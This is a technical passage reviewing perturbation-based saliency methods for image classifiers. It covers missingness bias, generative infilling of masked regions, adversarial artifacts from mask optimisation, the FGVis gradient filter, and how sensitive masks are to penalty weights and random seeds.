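ResNet-50 changed its predictions quickly even when the least salient patches were blacked out first, and the new predictions shifted towards maze, crossword puzzle and carton. Once a quarter of the image was black, most of its new labels were far from the original ones in WordNet, a database that arranges words by meaning. The transformer mostly kept its label or moved to a related one. Other fill colours gave ResNet-50 much the same bias as black. Blur reduced the bias without eliminating it, but Jain and colleagues noted that they could still roughly identify objects in fully blurred images, so blur produces more familiar pictures partly because it removes less.

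Some of the gap between the two networks comes from their architecture. When Jain and colleagues blacked out patches for the transformer as well, it did worse than with dropped tokens but still much better than ResNet-50. Crude fills can also affect transformers, however. *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods* (Cohen, Chefer and Wolf, 2025) shows examples in which deleting, blurring or averaging randomly chosen pixels changed the predictions of a ResNet and a vision transformer, even though most of the image was still visible.

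The bias also affects explanations. Jain and colleagues ran LIME on ResNet-50 with eight different fill colours, and the regions it ranked highest agreed across colours little more than randomly chosen regions would. They also optimized masks for ResNet-50 with Fong and Vedaldi's method, on a 14 by 14 grid with black as the replacement. Removing the patches that these masks ranked highest changed the prediction about as often as removing random patches.

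That result is weaker evidence against optimized masks than it sounds. The masks filled deleted regions with black instead of Fong and Vedaldi's default blur, and the test had the same weakness as the masks, since removing any patches at all quickly flips ResNet-50's predictions. When Jain and colleagues retrained the network on images with half the patches missing, the test began to distinguish LIME's maps from random ones. However, an explanation of the retrained network may not hold for the original.

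Dropping tokens avoids both choosing a fill and retraining the model, but it does not work with the usual mask search, because a token is either present or absent and gradient descent needs mask values in between. Jain and colleagues left the transformer out of their mask experiment for this reason.

### Filling the gap with generated content

Another remedy is to fill the gap with content that could plausibly have been there. Chang and colleagues, in *Explaining Image Classifiers by Counterfactual Generation*, define the score of a partly deleted image as an average over all the ways of completing it:

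$$f_c(x_{\text{keep}}) = \mathbb{E}_{x_{\text{del}} \sim p(x_{\text{del}} \mid x_{\text{keep}})}\bigl[f_c(x_{\text{keep}}, x_{\text{del}})\bigr]$$

Replacement values for the deleted pixels $x_{\text{del}}$ are sampled from their conditional distribution given the remaining pixels. This distribution isn't known exactly, so a generative model approximates it.

The generator has to know which pixels are missing, so a mask value of 0.4 is no use to it. Chang and colleagues' method, FIDO, therefore searches over probabilities:

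1. Assign each mask cell a probability that its pixels stay, starting at 0.5.
2. Draw a batch of masks in which every cell is either on or off.
3. Let the generator fill the missing regions, and score the completed images.
4. Adjust the probabilities, using an approximate gradient, and return to step 2.

After 300 rounds, which take about a minute per image on one graphics processor, the probabilities form the saliency map.

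To isolate the effect of the fill, they ran the same preservation search with six replacements and tested the maps on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images. One measure was Dabkowski and Gal's saliency metric, which takes the smallest box around the selected pixels and enlarges that crop to full size. The score is the logarithm of the box's share of the image (counted as at least 5%) minus the logarithm of the class probability for the enlarged crop. Lower is better, so a small box that the network still recognizes scores well. They also measured how often the box failed to match a human-drawn one.

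| Replacement | Saliency metric | Localization error |
|---|---|---|
| Average colour | 0.836 | 53.1% |
| Blur | 0.766 | 51.6% |
| Random colours | 0.728 | 50.8% |
| Average of nearby kept pixels | 0.543 | 46.7% |
| Variational autoencoder | 0.433 | 50.2% |
| CA-GAN | −0.021 | 57.0% |

The last two rows show results for neural networks trained to complete images, of which CA-GAN is the stronger. It gave by far the best saliency metric but the worst localization. Chang and colleagues expected this mismatch because their maps select a few important pixels, while people draw boxes around whole objects. A box that always covers the central half of the image has a localization error of 46.9%, lower than five of the six methods, so localization error is a poor way to judge which fill is best.

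The generator did not help much without the on-or-off masks. Chang and colleagues combined CA-GAN with the ordinary search by rounding its continuous mask at a threshold. On 1,000 images, the saliency metric, where lower is better, ranged from 0.535 to 1.426 depending on the threshold, compared with −0.092 for FIDO with CA-GAN. FIDO with blur scored 0.763.

Agarwal and Nguyen added an inpainter to a deletion search and also changed the search. Their search starts from the intact image, removes the two cells of a 28 by 28 mask with the largest gradients at each step, and stops when the class probability reaches chance. On ImageNet, the localization error was 29.35% for their implementation of Fong and Vedaldi's method, 24.4% for the new search with blur and 24.03% with the inpainter, so nearly all of the improvement came from the search. On the deletion metric, where lower is better, the three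 scores were 0.165, 0.153 and 0.131, so the inpainter contributed more than half of the gain. But that metric sets removed pixels to zero, so the evaluation itself uses off-manifold images.

The two groups disagree about which objective suits a generator. Chang and colleagues chose preservation because their deletion masks contained more stray patterns, which arise because there are many ways to lower a class score and few to raise it. Agarwal and Nguyen chose deletion because an inpainter learns to fill holes in scenes. When they gave it only a bird and used it to generate the background, it added feathers and beaks there. Those fragments may raise the bird score, in which case part of a small preservation mask's high score comes from the generator.

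### When the generator puts the object back

Chang and colleagues tested their generators by removing random pixels from 1,000 images, filling the holes, and counting a high probability for the original class as a success. This test is reasonable for random holes, but in a deletion search, a generator that does well on it can redraw the deleted object. Suppose it does so in 70% of its samples, and the network scores those images 0.9 and the others 0.1. The average is 0.66, so the object appears to matter much less than it does.

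Whether this is an error depends on the question. The average over completions measures what the deleted pixels add to what the remaining pixels already show. If a visible tail makes it nearly certain that the picture contains a dog, the dog's head adds little, and a perfect generator would draw the head back in. Someone who wants to know whether the classifier used the head needs a fill without one, even if that fill is less likely.

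Chang and colleagues accept that their method can only be as good as its generator, and expect it to improve as generative models do. Better models should produce more realistic fills, but they can also be better at restoring what the mask removed. Lindl and colleagues found this when they built LaMa, a more recent inpainter, into LIME. In a photograph of rose hips, slivers of the fruit remained around the edge of the mask, and LaMa reconstructed the rose hips from them. To avoid this, Lindl and colleagues widen the mask. In their examples, a margin of 8 pixels removed the object and the classifier's confidence fell sharply.

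Over 100 images, the average saliency metric (lower is better) was −1.625 for ordinary LIME, −1.766 for LaMa without a margin, −1.816 with a 3-pixel margin and −1.692 with an 8-pixel margin. These differences are small compared with the variation between images. The 8-pixel margin did worse than no margin, perhaps because it also erases parts of neighbouring patches.

They also compared the realism of the edited images by the distance between Inception-v3's features for real and edited images. The distance was 6.7 for LaMa, 30.5 for LIME's flat colours and 56.5 for DeepFill, the older kind of inpainter that Agarwal and Nguyen had used. DeepFill's images were therefore less realistic than flat colour by this measure. The distance does not measure whether the object is gone, because a perfect restoration of the object would score extremely well.

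Generated fills can also make explanations less repeatable. Lindl and colleagues ran each method ten times per image and measured how well the rankings of the top ten patches agreed, on a scale from 0 to 1. Flat colours scored 0.889, LaMa 0.852 and DeepFill 0.723. Agarwal and Nguyen, by contrast, had reported that inpainting gave more consistent LIME maps than grey did, but they used different similarity measures and segmentations. Lindl and colleagues suggest that generated fills vary more because the content generated for one patch depends on which other patches are missing.

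Recent work fills the deleted part with diffusion models, which build an image by removing noise step by step and usually follow a text prompt. In *Photorealistic Inpainting for Perturbation-based Explanations in Ecological Monitoring*, Aghakishiyeva, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested a detector of harbor seals in drone photographs from Glacier Bay, Alaska. They outlined the seals in 44 images and used Stable Diffusion to replace them with ice or water. The detector then found no seals in 36 of the 44, which suggests that it responds to the animals and not to the scenery.

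When Aghakishiyeva and colleagues asked for boats instead, only 20 of the 44 edits contained a plausible boat, and the detector still reported a seal in 10 of those. They conclude that the detector confuses the textures and outlines of boats with those of seals. The generator could be partly responsible, because it had to fit each boat into a hole shaped like a seal. The researchers acknowledge that diffusion models introduce their own assumptions, and report that two similar-looking replacements led to no detection in one case and a detection with a confidence of 0.45 in the other.

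A prompt gives some control over what the generator draws. *Don't Just Look, Intervene* (2026), which tests models that answer questions about images, uses a second model to list what should and should not appear in the gap to make the correct answer false, then gives both lists to Stable Diffusion 2. Cohen and colleagues ask Stable Diffusion to fill the most relevant patches with the classifier's second-choice class, and count a success only if the prediction changes to that class. This rules out bizarre labels such as jigsaw puzzle, but it changes what the test measures, because the edit now adds evidence for one class as well as removing evidence for another. They replace at most half of the image, because beyond that the generator often just adds a second object. They also restrict the test to classes that Stable Diffusion can draw.

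All three studies apply a diffusion model to regions that another method has already selected, rather than using it within a mask search, partly because of the computing time. Aghakishiyeva and colleagues cite five days on one high-end graphics processor for 50,000 images, or about 8.6 seconds each. At that rate, a search with 300 steps and one fill per step would take about 43 minutes for one photograph, although faster models would considerably reduce this. Cohen and colleagues need only about 10 fills per image to test a finished map.

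## Masks that fool the network: adversarial artifacts of unconstrained search

Filling a deleted region crudely can disturb a network even when a person chose the region. Gradient descent makes this worse because it moves the mask in whatever direction changes the score most, including directions unrelated to the picture's content.

Adversarial examples come from the same kind of search. They are images that someone has changed slightly, often invisibly to people, so that a network misclassifies them. The attacker looks for a small change $\delta$ that makes the score $f_c(x_0+\delta)$ collapse. Rearranging the formula for the perturbed input shows that a mask also defines a change to the image:

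$$\tilde{x} = x_0 + \delta, \qquad \delta = (1-m)\odot(r-x_0)$$

Unlike the attacker, the mask search can move each pixel only towards its replacement. But a mask with one free value per pixel on a 224 by 224 image still has 50,176 adjustable values, and the deletion loss rewards any pattern of them that lowers the score. A pattern that works by exploiting quirks of the network, without removing or keeping real evidence, is an adversarial artifact.

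The loss does not keep the search away from off-manifold images, and according to *Model Interpretability and Rationale Extraction by Input Mask Optimization* (2025), optimizing an input quickly leads to them. *From Heatmaps to Structured Explanations of Image Classifiers* adds that the search finds artifacts more easily with finer masks, which have more values to adjust, and that this was one of the main barriers to high-resolution masks.

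### Many small effects add up

A linear classifier shows how a mask can succeed without finding anything. Suppose the logit is a constant plus one contribution from each of the 50,176 pixels. A random half of the pixels add 0.001 each, and the rest subtract 0.001 each. Removing a pixel sets its contribution to zero.

No region of this image matters, because a square of 35 by 35 pixels contains about as many positive as negative contributions, and covering it typically changes the logit by only about 0.035. But a mask that removes only the 25,088 pixels with positive contributions, each worth 0.001, lowers the logit by about 25.

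An area penalty of 0.0001 per pixel adds only about 2.5 to the loss, which still falls by more than 22. Gradient descent finds this mask easily, because removing any positive pixel lowers the score by 0.001 and adds only 0.0001 to the area penalty. The mask looks like random speckle.

A penalty above 0.001 per pixel would stop the speckle, but it could also stop the search from finding real objects. If an object covers 2,500 pixels and removing it lowers the logit by 2, each of its pixels contributes only 0.0008 on average. Lowering the mask's resolution helps more, because a 28 by 28 mask gives every pixel in a 64-pixel block the same value. In this example, its best pattern lowers the logit by only about 2.5, even with no area penalty. The usual remedies are low resolution, a smoothness penalty and random jitter.

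The idea that tiny changes accumulate comes from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), which showed that even a linear model has adversarial examples if its input has enough dimensions. When no pixel changes by more than a fixed amount, the total effect on the output can still grow with the number of pixels.

*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports significant non-linear behaviour in real networks even within a small distance of an image, and more of it in the adversarial direction than in a random one. The linear example therefore explains why many weak effects are dangerous, but not how a deep network is fooled.

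A small mask does not guarantee real evidence either. *A Simple Explanation for the Existence of Adversarial Examples* (2019) argues that adversarial examples that change only a few input values are a natural by-product of dividing a high-dimensional space into a limited number of classes. The argument applies only in part to masks, which have less freedom than an attacker who can set those values at will. Still, it means that a small area alone is a weak sign that a mask has found real evidence.

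### The cup and the pole

Fong and Vedaldi show two failures on photographs that GoogLeNet had classified correctly with high confidence. In the first, the search produced a mask with highly structured swirls along the rim of a cup. The edited picture still shows a cup, but the network no longer recognizes it. In the second, the mask should have deleted a pole, but it left the pole in place and put sharp, unnatural marks in the sky.

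Both searches already included a smoothness penalty. For the pole, Fong and Vedaldi used the same default area and smoothness weights that they used with blur for most of their results, but these weights did not prevent artifacts with a constant fill. They optimized the cup mask to work under constant, noise and blur replacement together, and this did not prevent artifacts either.

Dabkowski and Gal found the same problem independently. In their example, a classifier recognized a photograph with high confidence as a tabby cat, but no longer did after they applied an adversarial mask that changed the picture almost imperceptibly. Looking at the edited picture is therefore not a reliable way to catch an artifact.

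Fong and Vedaldi observed that constants and noise create artifacts more easily than blur because they can produce sharp colour contrasts. The pole picture shows why. Take two neighbouring pixels $u$ and $v$ in a patch of sky with uniform brightness $s$, and replace removed content with a constant $\mu$. The difference between them after the edit is

$$\tilde{x}(u)-\tilde{x}(v) = \bigl(m(u)-m(v)\bigr)(s - \mu)$$

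If the sky has brightness 0.8 and the fill 0.5, a mask that alternates between 0 and 1 creates stripes with a contrast of 0.3 in the empty sky. Blurring a uniform sky leaves it unchanged, so no mask can create contrast there. Noise is worse in one respect because it creates contrast even where the mask is uniform. If the noise values stay fixed during the search, the search can also pick out the values that push the score in the desired direction.

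Blur can still produce artifacts. Where the photograph has edges or texture, the mask can soften some details and not others, which can form a pattern of its own. Dabkowski and Gal also point out that blur removes little from scenes made up of broad, smooth shapes, such as seashores and mountains. Blur therefore leaves the most evidence in the image, even though it makes artifacts hardest to create. The Oregon State group uses blur because black or grey fills leave boundaries that the network treats as features, but checks that the network's confidence on the fully blurred image is close to zero.

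Dabkowski and Gal tried to avoid this by varying the replacement at random while training their mask-producing network. They used a strongly blurred copy of the image half of the time and a random colour with added noise the other half, so the network could not adapt its masks to one kind of fill. They say this greatly improved the masks. A network that produces masks for many images also has less opportunity to fit a pattern to one picture than a separate search for each image does, although they acknowledge that it could in theory learn adversarial masks.

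### Telling an artifact from evidence

A deletion mask can lower the score either by removing real evidence or by creating an artifact that disrupts the network, so the drop alone does not distinguish the two. The Oregon State group therefore uses the insertion metric as a check, showing the network only the selected pixels. These should restore the prediction if they contain real evidence, but do little to restore it if the mask merely disrupted the network.

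*Visualizing Deep Networks by Optimizing with Integrated Gradients* tested this on 5,000 ImageNet images by removing parts of I-GOS one at a time. The scores below are for VGG19 with 224 by 224 masks.

| Version of I-GOS | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0.034 | 0.525 |
| Without smoothness penalty | 0.031 | 0.371 |
| Without random noise added to the image | 0.056 | 0.419 |

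Without the smoothness penalty, the deletion score improves slightly and the insertion score falls by almost a third. A researcher who looked only at deletion would conclude the penalty does harm. With a 28 by 28 mask, removing the penalty lowers the insertion score only from 0.570 to 0.518, since a mask that coarse already rules out most fine patterns.

However, a low insertion score does not prove that a mask is an artifact. In the earlier dogsled example, the network needs both a dog and a sled, so the best deletion mask removes only one of them. The removed region is real evidence, but keeping it alone would not restore the label.

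One of the I-GOS examples, a photograph of a daddy longlegs, falls between the two cases. Without the added noise, the mask covered only scattered pieces of the legs, and the group suggests that breaking each leg may have been enough to lower the confidence. With the noise, the mask covered the legs entirely and the insertion score improved. The mask made without noise interfered with something the network uses, but didn't show clearly what it was. The group also found that optimization works badly when the network's confidence is below 0.01 or its prediction is wrong, and shows one such case where the score did not recover until nearly every pixel was restored.

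Another check is to change how the image is edited. To avoid mask artifacts, Dabkowski and Gal's saliency metric uses a rectangular crop instead of a masked image. Cropping discards the mask's fine pattern, so the classifier has to recognize the class from untouched pixels. However, the crop includes everything in the rectangle, so a scattered artifact that happens to surround the object could still pass.

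### What the transfer test shows

Fong and Vedaldi tested whether their finished masks depended on fine details. They blurred each mask further and converted it to an on-or-off mask, using thresholds from 0 to 0.95 in steps of 0.05. With thresholds between 0.2 and 0.6, the simplified masks tended to cover the region the original mask picked out. Fong and Vedaldi then used these simplified masks to edit 5,000 ImageNet images with constant, noise and blur replacement.

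GoogLeNet's probability for the class fell quickly as the threshold rose with all three operators, although the search had used only one. This is good evidence that the masks' effect did not come from delicate patterns such as the swirls on the cup, which blurring and thresholding would have destroyed, and it supports the claim that the location of the deleted region mattered.

The test is a weaker measure of how precisely the masks located the evidence. Raising the threshold deletes more of the image, and the test did not include randomly placed regions of the same size for comparison. Given the missingness bias that Jain and colleagues found, some of the fall under constant and noise replacement may be caused by the holes themselves. Fong and Vedaldi also ran the test on the same network used to produce the masks, with the remedies for artifacts already in place. The result therefore shows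 that those remedies worked on average, but it does not rule out an artifact in any particular mask or show what an unconstrained search would produce.

### Masks on adversarial images

The mask search's tendency to find patterns that drive the score can help detect adversarial images. Fong and Vedaldi used a published attack to make adversarial versions of photographs, then computed masks for both the clean and the attacked images. The masks for the attacked images looked abnormal. They then trained AlexNet, an older convolutional network, to distinguish clean from attacked images using only the masks. It was right 93.6% of the time, much more often than with heat maps from other methods.

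They also applied each mask to its attacked image. The network's label for the clean image ranked first again in 40.64% of 5,000 cases and was among the top five in all of them. The correct label ranked first in 37.32%. The search had minimized the probability of the false label, so some other class had to rank first, and the clean label was an obvious candidate. Their default operator, blur, also smooths away fine patterns like those that attacks add. The recovery suggests that the mask covered at least part of what fooled the network, but in most cases it did not undo the attack.

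The Oregon State group used I-GOS to compare insertion curves for natural and attacked images. In their examples, restoring a small part of a natural photograph was often enough for a confident prediction, but the network gave the adversarial label only after almost the whole attacked image was restored. They say they do not offer this as a defence, because an attacker could concentrate the changes on the regions that a mask would select. The same caution applies to the 93.6%, which Fong and Vedaldi measured on one kind of attack, by an attacker who was not trying to evade the detector.

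### Filtering gradients at full resolution

Coarse and smooth masks prevent artifacts by excluding all fine detail, which is a serious loss when the evidence is a wire fence or a tiny lesion. *Interpretable and Fine-Grained Visual Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (Wagner, Köhler and colleagues, 2019) introduced FGVis, which keeps full resolution and restricts the gradient instead. FGVis has a separate mask value for every colour channel of every pixel, or 150,528 values for a 224 by 224 image, and uses no smoothness penalty. It replaces removed content with grey.

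The idea is that the edited image may contain only features that the original image already had in the same place. For the common ReLU networks, whose neurons output zero or a positive number, the rule is that a neuron's activation $h$ on the edited image should lie between zero and its activation $h_0$ on the original. The search works as follows:

1. Run the network on the original image and record $h_0$ for every neuron.
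2. Run the network normally on the edited image to get the score and each $h$.
3. Send the gradient back through the network, but set it to zero at every neuron whose $h$ is outside its bounds.
4. Update the mask with the gradient that remains, and return to step 2.

If $\bar\gamma$ is the gradient arriving at a neuron, the gradient passed on is

$$\gamma = \bar\gamma\,[\,0 \le h \le h_0\,]$$

where the square brackets equal 1 if the condition is true and 0 otherwise. A neuron with an activation of 2.0 on the original passes its gradient on at 1.4 but not at 2.3. One that was silent on the original is blocked as soon as it starts to respond.

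Wagner and colleagues filter only the gradient, which leaves the network's predictions intact and adds no setting to tune. Capping the activations directly would have changed the network they wanted to explain. Filtering is less strict, though, because an activation can still end up outside its bounds, and the filter then blocks both the gradient that would bring it back and the one that would push it further out.

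To test the filter, they asked for explanations of classes that were not in the picture. They took 1,000 ImageNet images that the network classified correctly with a probability of at least 0.995. For each image, they chose the class the network considered least likely and started from a fully grey image. The search could then restore any part of the photograph, with no area penalty, to maximize that class's probability. A faithful method should fail, because the photograph contains no evidence for the class.

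Without the filter, the search succeeded on all 1,000 images for each of four networks: AlexNet, VGG16, GoogLeNet and ResNet-50. From a photograph of an agama lizard, it produced a picture that VGG16 classified as a limousine with probability 1. With the filter, it succeeded on two images for VGG16, both with low confidence, and on none for the other three networks.

They repeated the test on a completely black image, with 998 classes as targets. The unfiltered search again succeeded every time, while the filtered search succeeded at most 0.1% of the time. A black image contains no object to restore, but with a grey replacement each mask value sets a shade between black and grey in one colour channel, so the mask itself can form a picture.

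These tests show that the filter stops a search from creating false evidence, but they do not show that it stops a deletion search from removing real evidence in a misleading way, because the rule allows a mask to lower activations towards zero. The speckled mask from the linear example would pass, since it only removes existing contributions.

Wagner and colleagues evaluated their deletion masks with the deletion metric. On ResNet-50, FGVis scored 0.064, better than the 0.108 of RISE, which averages the effects of thousands of random masks and was the best of the earlier methods they listed. This score is weak evidence that the deletion masks are free of artifacts, because the I-GOS experiment shows that the metric can reward artifacts, and Wagner and colleagues computed it by filling removed pixels with the same grey they used in the search. The ResNet-50 masks also had a grid-like pattern,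 which was visible to a lesser extent even outside the object. Wagner and colleagues left this pattern for later research. Optimized masks in hidden layers can show grids too.

A test with a different kind of edit is more convincing. Preservation masks for VGG16 kept the yellow of school buses but did not consistently keep the colour of minivans, which suggested that the network relied on colour for school buses but not for minivans. Wagner and colleagues then swapped the colour channels of whole photographs, without a mask. On average, 8.3% of the 42 correctly classified school buses kept their label, compared with 83.3% of the 21 minivans. The groups are small, but the difference is large and consistent with the masks.

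Fine masks also proved useful on photographs of the retina. Wagner and colleagues trained a network to detect diabetic eye disease and compared its deletion masks with lesions that four experts had marked in 89 images. For the smallest lesions, red dots a few pixels wide, the masks detected 86.0% of the images with them, compared with 50% for an earlier method based on coarse heat maps. Both methods had to overlap the marked area by half. These figures do not include false alarms.

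Others have since used the filter on newer networks. *HyenaPixel* (2024) applied it to transformers and convolutional networks because an ordinary mask search can favour adversarial masks.

### Whether an artifact is a true fact about the network

One could reasonably object that a method that suppresses these artifacts hides a real property of the network. If marks in the sky stop GoogLeNet from recognising the pole, then GoogLeNet really is sensitive to marks in the sky. Fong and Vedaldi partly agree, calling artifacts informative because they explain some of the network's behaviour, but say that they want to describe that behaviour under normal operating conditions.

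One theory of adversarial examples supports this reply. *Towards Explaining Adversarial Examples Phenomenon in Artificial Neural Networks* (2021) summarizes the theory: networks learn features that predict the correct label well on ordinary data but stop being useful after small adversarial changes. If that is right, some patterns that look like noise to people are evidence the network uses on ordinary photographs. A mask that deletes such a pattern would then be a correct explanation, however strange it looks, and a smoothness penalty would suppress it.

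The reply holds for questions about edited images, such as how an attacker could fool a classifier. It also holds for an ordinary explanation if the pattern was in the photograph before the edit, but fails if the mask created it. The marks in the sky were not in the original picture, so they cannot be part of why GoogLeNet classified it correctly, and the limousine drawn from a lizard does not explain how the network recognized the lizard.

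The distinction is harder to apply when a mask keeps unaltered pixels but scatters them, because the gaps between them create new edges. *Interpretability of Machine Learning Methods Applied to Neuroimaging* (Thibeau-Sutre, Collin and colleagues, 2022), a review of explanation methods for brain scans, lists artifacts as a drawback of optimized masks and uses the pole as its example. When a strange-looking edit lowers the score, a simpler edit at the same location can help show whether the location or the pattern caused the drop. In the pole picture, blurring a plain rectangle of sky should leave the score almost unchanged if the marks themselves caused the drop.

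## Area and smoothness penalties, and how much the settings matter

To keep the search away from patterns like the swirls on the cup, Fong and Vedaldi charge the mask for its size and roughness, keep it coarse, and shift the picture slightly while the search runs. Their full deletion loss is

$$L(m) = \lambda_1 \lVert 1-m \rVert_1 + \lambda_2 \sum_u \lVert \nabla m(u) \rVert_\beta^\beta + \mathbb{E}_\tau\bigl[f_c\bigl(\tilde{x}_\tau(M)\bigr)\bigr]$$

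The search adjusts the coarse mask $m$ of 28 by 28 cells. $M$ is $m$ enlarged and smoothed with a Gaussian blur of width 5 pixels. The perturbed image $\tilde{x}_\tau(M)$ is made from the photograph shifted by $\tau$ pixels, and the last term averages the score over random shifts.

The first term is the area penalty from the plain deletion loss. The smoothness penalty, weighted by $\lambda_2$, is the total variation of the mask, which is the sum of the differences between each mask value and its neighbours, each raised to the power $\beta$.

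Fong and Vedaldi minimize the loss with Adam, a form of gradient descent that adapts the step for each mask value to the recent size of its gradient. They take 300 steps with a learning rate of 0.1, $\lambda_1 = 0.0001$, $\lambda_2 = 0.01$, $\beta = 3$ and shifts of 0 to 3 pixels. They start from the blurred disc mask described earlier.

### What each term does to the mask

The area penalty is weak at its published weight. Removing one of the mask's 784 cells adds 0.0001 to the loss, and removing all of them adds only 0.078, whereas the predicted probability can fall by nearly 1 if the prediction was confident. A cell is therefore worth removing if that lowers the probability by more than 0.01 percentage points.

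Raising $\lambda_1$ tenfold makes the mask leave out cells that contribute only a little, and at a high enough weight the mask removes nothing. Lowering $\lambda_1$ lets the mask spread into areas that hardly affect the score.

The smoothness penalty is much stronger. Suppose the mask removes a square of 10 by 10 cells, which costs 0.01 in area. The square has 40 cell edges around it, and if the mask jumps from 1 to 0 at each edge, the smoothness penalty is 0.4. The exponent makes a gradual border far cheaper. Spreading the change evenly over $n$ cells costs

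$$n\left(\frac{1}{n}\right)^{\beta} = n^{1-\beta}$$

per edge, before the weight. With $\beta = 1$ a ramp costs as much as a jump. With $\beta = 3$ a ramp four cells wide costs one sixteenth as much, which brings the 0.4 down to about 0.025 if the corners are ignored. This is why the published masks have soft edges, and it makes their exact outline a product of the exponent as well as of the network.

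Lowering $\lambda_2$ allows sharper outlines and, eventually, the artifacts the smoothness penalty is meant to prevent. In the cup example, both weights were a tenth of the default and the learning rate was ten times higher. Raising $\lambda_2$ alone to a very high value leaves two options, removing nothing or removing the whole image, because both masks are perfectly smooth. The area penalty for removing the whole image is only 0.078.

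The random shift adds no penalty. When the image moves by two pixels, a mask that disturbs the network only if its pattern lines up exactly with the pixels underneath will fail, but a mask that covers a dog 80 pixels wide will still cover nearly all of it.

### Small objects and the 2017 tests

These settings discourage masks that remove only a small object. Removing a single isolated cell adds at least 0.04 to the smoothness penalty, because the cell has four sharp edges, while the 10 by 10 square adds 0.004 per cell. A single cell is also only 8 pixels wide, so after a Gaussian blur of width 5 its centre is only about one third removed. Removing the centre almost completely takes a block of about 3 by 3 cells, or 24 by 24 pixels.

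Fong and Vedaldi blamed the area and smoothness penalties for their masks missing very small objects in the pointing game on COCO, where the masks scored 37.5%. On the difficult images, the masks scored 30.64%, about the same as Grad-CAM (30.59%) but well below contrastive excitation backprop (41.99%).

Their control experiments support this diagnosis. In one, they slid a soft circle of blur across each image and pointed at the spot where it lowered the score most, which gave 45.41%. In the other, they used circles of various sizes, kept the 10% with the strongest effect, and pointed at the centre of the smallest of these, which gave 42.31%. Both methods use blur, as the masks do, and the second also looks for a small region with a large effect. Neither has a penalty to balance or a search that can get stuck, and both did better than the optimized mask.

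The masks did better at localization, in which the tester turns a map into a box around the main object. Fong and Vedaldi used about 50,000 ImageNet images and counted a box as wrong if the area it shared with the human-drawn box was less than half of the two boxes' combined area. They cut off each map in three ways: at a fixed value, at a fixed share of its total intensity, and at a multiple of its mean. They tuned each cutoff on separate images. The table gives the percentage of wrong boxes.

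| Method | Fixed value | Share of intensity | Multiple of mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 46.0 | 43.9 | 41.7 |
| Excitation backprop | 46.1 | 38.7 | 39.0 |
| Grad-CAM | 48.1 | 48.0 | 47.5 |
| Sliding occluder | 51.2 | 49.4 | 48.6 |
| Optimized mask | 44.0 | 43.1 | 43.2 |

The mask's error hardly depends on the cutoff rule, probably because most of its values are already close to 0 or 1. But the fixed central box that Chang and colleagues tested, which is the same for every image, has an error of 46.9%, only three or four percentage points higher than the mask's.

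Fong and Vedaldi did not use their default settings for the localization test or the pointing game. For both, they raised the area weight to 0.001 and lowered $\beta$ to 2. For localization, they also minimized the scores of the top five predicted classes instead of one. The masks in their illustrations therefore come from a different version of the loss than the masks used in these tests.

### Score, area and smoothness have no common unit

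The weight $\lambda_1$ sets how much the probability must fall to justify blurring one more cell, and nothing in the network or the photograph determines its value. Suppose that blurring a dog's face, which takes up 60 cells, lowers the probability to 0.10, and that blurring the whole dog, which takes up 300, lowers it to 0.05. Leaving smoothness aside, the losses at the default weight are 0.106 for the face and 0.080 for the dog, so the search selects the whole dog. At the weight used for localization, they are 0.16 and 0.35, so it selects the face. The first mask suggests that the network relies on the entire animal and the second that it relies on the face, although the network is the same.

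Both masks accurately show what happens when that region is blurred, but a reader sees only one of them, usually without being told how the other would have looked. In *Saliency as a Schedule*, Singh and Namboodiri make a related practical complaint that the penalty weights have to be balanced against the main loss and each other, then tuned again for each dataset.

Some regions are never the best mask at any weight. In the photograph of two Pomeranians, for example, suppose each dog covers 150 cells and the probability is 0.9 with both visible, 0.8 with one and 0 with neither. Removing one dog is better than removing nothing only if $\lambda_1$ is below about 0.0007, and better than removing both only if it is above about 0.005. No weight satisfies both conditions. As the weight rises past 0.003, the best mask jumps from 300 cells to none, so gradually changing the weight does not produce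 a gradual series of masks.

The effect of a penalty weight also depends on the rest of the loss. A weight chosen for probabilities is too small for logits, which can fall by 10 or more. If the mask has one value per pixel, a weight of 0.0001 means that removing a fifth of the image adds slightly more than 1 to the loss, which no drop in probability can offset.

The same problem makes published weights hard to compare. *Visualizing Deep Networks by Optimizing with Integrated Gradients* lists area weights from 0.01 to 1, which are 100 to 10,000 times Fong and Vedaldi's default. At a weight of 1, the total loss was about 0.6. A summed penalty would exceed that if even one cell were removed, so the penalty must be an average over the mask.

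The Oregon State group also tested the weights directly in that comparison. They raised the area and smoothness weights together, by a factor of 100 in two steps, and measured both I-GOS and the original search on VGG19 with 28 by 28 masks.

| Area and smoothness weights | I-GOS deletion | I-GOS insertion | Original deletion | Original insertion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 and 0.2 | 0.083 | 0.542 | 0.106 | 0.534 |
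| 0.1 and 2 | 0.086 | 0.562 | 0.118 | 0.531 |
| 1 and 20 | 0.090 | 0.570 | 0.134 | 0.521 |

For I-GOS, heavier penalties worsened deletion scores slightly and improved insertion scores, as one would expect if the penalties suppress artifacts. For the original search, they worsened both. The group therefore used the heaviest weights for I-GOS and the lightest for the original search, so the best weights also depend on the optimizer. The average scores change fairly little over a hundredfold range of weights, which is reassuring for comparisons between methods, but they do not measure how much the mask for any one photograph changed.

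Wagner and colleagues use a line search to choose the weight $\lambda$ separately for each explanation of the top class. The user doesn't have to tune it, but the search still needs a rule for choosing the best mask. Wagner and colleagues also found that the masks hardly depended on the learning rate at higher weights.

### How much the other settings change the mask

Bansal, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020), in *SAM*, measured how much several methods' maps change when the user alters a setting. They used 1,735 ImageNet images and four networks: GoogLeNet, ResNet-50, and a version of each trained to withstand small adversarial changes. For Fong and Vedaldi's method, they varied the blur width, the number of steps and the random seed, but not the penalty weights.

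The original method starts its search from a centred disc, so changing the random seed has little effect. Bansal and colleagues argue that this biases the search towards ImageNet's centred objects and may not suit other datasets. They therefore started from random masks and compared the results of five seeds using the structural similarity index, which is 1 for identical images. The average was 0.741 for GoogLeNet and 0.722 for ResNet-50. LIME's maps were less repeatable, at 0.586 and 0.555.

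The test results also varied between seeds. For ResNet-50, the average insertion score was 0.618, and the score for a given image typically had a standard deviation of 0.056 across seeds. The average localization error was 26.5%, with a standard deviation of 18.9 percentage points, so whether a box counts as correct can depend on the seed.

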